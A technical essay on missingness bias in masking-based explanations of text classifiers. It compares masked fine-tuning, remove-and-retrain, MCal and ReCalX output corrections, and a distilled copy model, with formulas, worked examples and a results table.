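A negative sufficiency means the classifier was more confident with only a few words visible than with the whole text. Hase and colleagues think good scores are easier to get when the reduced inputs are unfamiliar, because a search can then find sets of words that push the confidence to 0 or 1. They conclude that it would be wrong to prefer the ordinary models just because those models seem easier to explain.

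The results for integrated gradients partly fit this reading. The method can't exploit odd responses by trial and error, and its sufficiency improved on all five collections in the main comparison. But its comprehensiveness fell on four of the five, which may have another cause. A classifier trained on texts with most of their words missing must learn to use whatever evidence is left. In the article about the football club's finances, an ordinary classifier's probability of Sports dropped to 0.40 without "goalkeeper" and "midfielder". A classifier with this training might give 0.80 because it has learned to use "league" and "stadium". Comprehensiveness would then be lower because the classifier relies on more words, and the scores alone don't show whether it fell for this reason or because an artefact was lost.

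The copies used in training lacked at least 50% of their tokens, whereas the comprehensiveness test removed 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. The three lower levels were therefore outside the training range, as is masking a single word.

### Masked fine-tuning

In their masked fine-tuning, Madsen and colleagues leave half of each batch unmasked. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate uniformly between 0% and 100%, then mask each token with that probability. Every batch contains both kinds of text because alternating between them from one step to the next can make training oscillate. The validation set, which is used to decide when to stop training, also contains an unmasked and a masked copy of each text.

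This way of drawing masks suits Shapley values remarkably well. Consider the $n-1$ words other than word $i$, and suppose each is a single token. The chance that exactly the set $S$ stays visible is

$$\int_0^1 r^{\,n-1-|S|}\,(1-r)^{|S|}\,dr = \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}$$

where $r$ is the masking rate. The right-hand side is the weight of $S$ in the Shapley formula, so the classifier trains on each combination of visible words as often as the Shapley average requires. LIME's standard program is close to this too, because it draws the number of hidden words uniformly.

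Few of the masked training copies resemble the inputs used for one-word scores. In a 400-token document, every number of masks from 0 to 400 is equally likely, so only one masked copy in 401 has a single mask. A developer who only needs one-word scores should draw low masking rates more often.

Madsen and colleagues applied the method to their 16 collections and two sizes of RoBERTa, with five seeds each. They report that accuracy on complete texts did not fall, and that it rose on some collections, perhaps because masking discourages overfitting. The models needed up to about twice as many passes through the data. Training only on masked texts reduced accuracy and often failed to converge. Masked fine-tuning sometimes failed with the larger RoBERTa on bAbI-2 and bAbI-3, which are artificial stories with questions, with up to three of the five seeds failing. The average over all collections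 excludes the failed runs, so the finding that accuracy did not fall applies only to the successful ones.

On fully masked texts, the adapted models matched the majority-class baseline, which ordinary models had not. Madsen and colleagues also mention that training without any masks often worked if masked texts were used to choose the best epoch. If choosing when to stop can be enough to get a suitable model, the response to masks must change considerably during ordinary fine-tuning.

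The training loss favours outputs close to neutral, but neither group tested neutrality directly. The published results show only better accuracy and more familiar internal vectors.

### Whether the explanations improve

Madsen and colleagues tested gradient methods with the same stepwise masking as leave-one-out and beam search, in steps of 10%. The table shows results for the smaller RoBERTa on the film-review sentences of SST-2. The first column of figures is the average gap in accuracy compared with random masking. The second gives that gap as a share of the one that would result if accuracy fell to its fully masked level at the first step.

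| Explanation | Average gap, in points | Share of the reference gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 171% |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 106% |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 16.6 | 55% |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 45% |
| Gradient | 12.2 | 40% |
| Gradient times input, unsigned | 7.1 | 24% |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | −12% |

Signed scores can exceed 100% because masking only the words that favour the correct label can push accuracy below the fully masked level.

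Among unsigned methods, leave-one-out beats the plain gradient by 4.4 points and integrated gradients by 2.9. Its lead is much larger among signed methods, but it doesn't hold everywhere. On bAbI-2, unsigned leave-one-out and the gradient both scored 28.5, while signed leave-one-out scored 40.2 and signed integrated gradients 40.3.

The test also favours leave-one-out in two ways. First, both replace words with the mask token, and masked fine-tuning does not make the comparison less circular. Second, integrated gradients started from a zero vector, which the classifier had not seen in training. Hase and colleagues started it from mask-token vectors, which would have been a better choice here.

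The table doesn't show whether masked fine-tuning made the explanations more faithful, because it contains no ordinary RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this gap but argue that the comparison is impossible, since their test is only valid for a model that can handle masks. That is true of their test, but one could compare the two kinds of model by planting the same clue, such as the invented agency name, in the training data of both.

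### Retraining after removal

ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test that Pham and colleagues used, avoids unfamiliar inputs by training each new classifier on texts with the same kind of gaps as the test texts. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2026) describes the shift caused by altered inputs as a major concern with tests that don't retrain.

The original version of ROAR can make a correct explanation look wrong when words are redundant. If an article about a club contains both "goalkeeper" and "midfielder", the retrained classifier does just as well without one of them, even if the explanation was right to mark that word as important. Recursive ROAR avoids this by recomputing the scores after every step, so that the other word is removed next.

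Both versions take a lot of computation. With steps of 10% and five seeds, the recursive version needs 50 training runs for each explanation method, as well as explanations for all the training texts. In Madsen and colleagues' split of SST-2, the training and validation sets together contain 67,349 texts and the test set contains 872. Masked fine-tuning needs five training runs in all, and explanations for only the 872 test texts.

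Retraining can also cause label leakage. The importance scores that determine which words are removed from the training texts depend on the correct label, so the new classifier can learn the label from which words are missing. Madsen and colleagues suspect that this makes accuracy rise and fall as more words are removed. It may also explain part of the gap between the two tests on SST-2, where the gradient scored 26% under Recursive ROAR and 40% with masked fine-tuning, although the models also differed. More fundamentally, ROAR tests a series of new classifiers, while masked fine-tuning produces one that can be both tested and used.

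### Correcting only the output

Masked fine-tuning requires access to the network's weights. Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper correction called MCal, which leaves the network as it is and adjusts its raw scores. If $z$ is the list of raw scores for a masked document, the corrected scores are

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ a list of constants, one per class. For the four topics of AG News, this takes 16 weights and 4 constants. If masking raised the raw score of Sci/Tech by 1 in every article, a constant of −1 for Sci/Tech would cancel the shift.

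To fit the map, they run the network on complete documents and on randomly masked copies. The target for each copy is the class $\hat c(x)$ that the network predicted for the complete document $x$, so no labels are necessary. The loss is

$$-\ln\,\mathrm{softmax}_{\hat c(x)}\bigl(W z(x_{\setminus M}) + b\bigr)$$

This loss is convex in $W$ and $b$, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. It can still reach different solutions, contrary to what Sridhar and colleagues infer from convexity. For example, adding the same constant to every entry of $b$ doesn't change the softmax output, so the loss stays the same.

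The shift usually grows with the share of masked words, so they recommend fitting a separate map for each masking rate, and they use the map whose rate is closest to the share of words masked in the document. Fitting took at most five seconds in their timing experiment.

Their language tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with "UNKWORDS" as the placeholder, on multiple-choice questions from two medical collections, MedQA and MedMCQA, at masking rates from 0% to 90%. A Llama fine-tuned on masked questions still had a KL bias of 0.170 nats on MedQA and 0.152 on MedMCQA. For comparison, the KL value for a shift from 50/50 to 80/20 between two classes is 0.19. On MedQA, separate maps reduced the bias more than a single map did, without lowering accuracy.

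Sridhar and colleagues conclude from all their tests, most of them on medical images and tables, that MCal is often better than retraining. The comparison favors MCal, though, because it had a map for every masking rate in the test, while they fine-tuned the retrained models with each feature masked at a probability of one half. At that probability, a 400-word text would almost always have between 40% and 60% of its words masked. They suspect that the separate maps explain MCal's advantage, and they found that a single map usually did worse than retraining. Masked fine-tuning, which uses a full range of rates, would have been a stronger baseline.

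### Is the bias superficial?

Because such a small correction worked, Sridhar and colleagues argue that missingness bias is often a superficial artefact of the output. Their results support this for how often the classifier predicts each class overall. But an explanation needs the right output for each masked document, which is much harder to achieve by adjusting the scores afterwards.

The toy classifier for two-word reviews gave 0.30 to "[MASK] film" and 0.70 to "[MASK] plot", where the neutral values were 0.55 and 0.45. Its outputs for "great [MASK]" and "dull [MASK]", 0.90 and 0.10, were already correct. All four texts have half of their words masked, so they share one map. If the map works on the log-odds and leaves 0.90 and 0.10 unchanged, it also leaves every other value unchanged, so it can't correct the first two outputs.

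A similar limit applies to the ranking of words. When a program masks one word at a time, every masked copy has the same masking rate, so they all get the same map. In a two-class classifier, a map that stretches and shifts the log-odds keeps the one-word scores in the same order. It can restore the sign of "slow" in the earlier review, but "the" will still rank above "fine". The order can change if there are more classes or if the map uses the two raw scores separately, but two masked documents with identical raw scores always get identical corrections, even if one needed none.

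For long documents, the maps may not help one-word scores. Masking one word of a 400-word article masks 0.25% of it, and the closest of the ten rates is 0%. The map for that rate was trained on complete texts, with the network's own predictions as targets, so it contains no information about masks. Training can also reduce this map's loss indefinitely by multiplying all the scores by an ever larger number, which only makes the classifier more confident.

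The target also introduces an error because it keeps only the top class and discards its probability. The classifier predicted Sports when "goalkeeper" was kept or replaced with "manager" or "striker", and these three words together have an 80% chance. The best output under this loss is therefore 0.80, while missing-word neutrality requires 0.75. The difference is small when the classifier is nearly certain about most documents, and larger when many are close to the decision boundary.

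These tests also use a different setup from a BERT document classifier. Llama's classes were the letters of the answer options, so a correction might remove a general preference for "A", which has no counterpart in news topics. "UNKWORDS" is an ordinary string of characters, not a token trained to mark a gap. The measurements of explanation quality used brain scans, and the evidence for text is a few selected examples, such as a question to GPT-4o-mini in which the word "hematuria" gained importance after correction. Sridhar and colleagues say that medical experts need to review such changes and that faithfulness needs further testing. They also accept that the bias of some models may be harder to correct. None of these studies tests MCal on BERT's mask token.

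### Calibrating against the true labels

*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) proposes another way to correct the classifier's output. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the documents it gives a 0.70 probability of Sports should be sports articles. A classifier that is calibrated on complete documents may not be calibrated on masked ones.

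To show how this affects explanations, Decker and colleagues define the predictive power of a set of words, $v(S)$, as the reduction in average loss when those words become visible. They prove that

$$v(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset) + I(f_S; Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S)$$

where $P_Y$ contains the class frequencies, $f_\emptyset$ is the output with everything hidden, and $f_S$ the output with only $S$ visible. The middle term is the information that this output carries about the label. The last is the calibration error, again measured as a KL divergence.

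The first term is zero if the classifier's predicted probabilities for a fully masked document equal the class frequencies, which is almost the same as empty-document neutrality. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, but the classifier gives a fully masked review a 0.80 probability of being positive. The first term is then 0.22 nats. If revealing a set of uninformative words moves the output to 0.50, these words are credited with 0.22 nats of predictive power although they contain no information about the label.

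The ReCalX correction divides the raw scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. ReCalX uses the true labels to fit a separate temperature for each range of masking rates. In the experiments, the fitting used 200 validation examples per collection, with ten altered copies at each level.

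ReCalX divides the logits by a positive temperature, which never changes which class ranks first. Decker and colleagues count this as an advantage because it preserves the classifier's decisions, but it also prevents ReCalX from undoing a shift towards the wrong class. If a spam filter's average spam probability is 0.10 but an empty message gets 0.70, a higher temperature can only bring the 0.70 down towards 0.50. MCal can bring it down to 0.10 by adding a constant to the logits.

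Decker and colleagues found that their models were poorly calibrated on altered inputs, and that ReCalX reduced the error and made explanations more stable. Their classifiers worked on tables and images, so the result for text is open. They also give a bound on how far calibration errors can distort the explanation of a single input. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the mean squared difference from the explanation of a perfectly calibrated model is at most

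$$2\,\mathrm{CE}_{\max} + \sqrt{8 \ln(1/\delta)}$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_{\max}$ is the largest calibration error over all sets of visible features. For 95% confidence the second term alone is 4.9. Occlusion scores and Shapley values in probabilities lie between −1 and 1, so their squared difference can never exceed 4, and the bound has no practical force. The decomposition of predictive power is the more useful result.

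The methods differ mainly in what they change and in the target they set for a masked document. The last column shows the result of applying each target to the sentence with "goalkeeper" masked, assuming ideal training.

| Method | What changes | Target for a masked document | Probability of Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Training, masked fine-tuning | the whole network | the true label | 0.70 |
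| ReCalX | one temperature per range of masking rates | the true label | as close to 0.70 as one temperature allows |
| MCal | an affine map per masking rate | the class predicted for the complete document | 0.80, if an affine map can reach it |
| Missing-word neutrality | | the probabilities predicted for the complete document | 0.75 |

### Which classifier is being explained

The main objection to masked training is that it produces a different classifier. Suppose an ordinary classifier depends on the name of a news agency at the top of most sports articles. In the masked copies, the name is often hidden while the label is still Sports, so the network has to learn from words such as "striker" and "league" as well. An explanation of the new classifier may correctly give the agency's name a low score, but it would not help an editor understand why the old classifier labeled last year's articles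 as it did.

Similar accuracy doesn't answer this objection, because two classifiers can agree on nearly every document and depend on different words.

The usual reply is to deploy the adapted classifier, so that people explain the same classifier they use. Madsen and colleagues treat this as a requirement. I find the reply convincing for a classifier still in development, especially since accuracy drops only slightly and less dependence on a single word is often welcome. It doesn't help with a classifier already in use whose past decisions need explaining. Madsen and colleagues concede that developers have to plan for their method in advance.

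Correcting a classifier's outputs comes closer to explaining the existing classifier than retraining does, because the network stays the same. But the correction still changes the scores used to calculate the explanation, and ReCalX moves them towards the true labels. If the original classifier responds to masked documents in ways the labels don't justify, the corrected scores partly reflect the data rather than the classifier.

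A further option is to keep the original classifier for complete documents and train a copy of it for masked ones. Jethani and colleagues' EVAL-X also uses a separate model trained on reduced inputs, but only to evaluate explanations. Hase and colleagues object that scores from such a model may not reflect the classifier that does the actual work. Using the original classifier's probabilities as targets instead of the labels would meet much of this objection. If $p$ is the original's output and $q$ the copy's, the loss is

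$$-\sum_k p_k(x)\,\ln q_k(x_{\setminus M})$$

With randomly chosen masks, the copy's training loss is smallest when $q_k$ equals the original's average output over everything the hidden words could be, which is the definition of missing-word neutrality. The occlusion score becomes $p_c(x) - q_c(x_{\setminus i})$. For "goalkeeper" it would be 0.92 − 0.75, or 0.17, and computing it would take one run of each network. The copy will make errors, but a developer can estimate them by grouping masked documents in the same way as when testing a mask token for missing-word neutrality.
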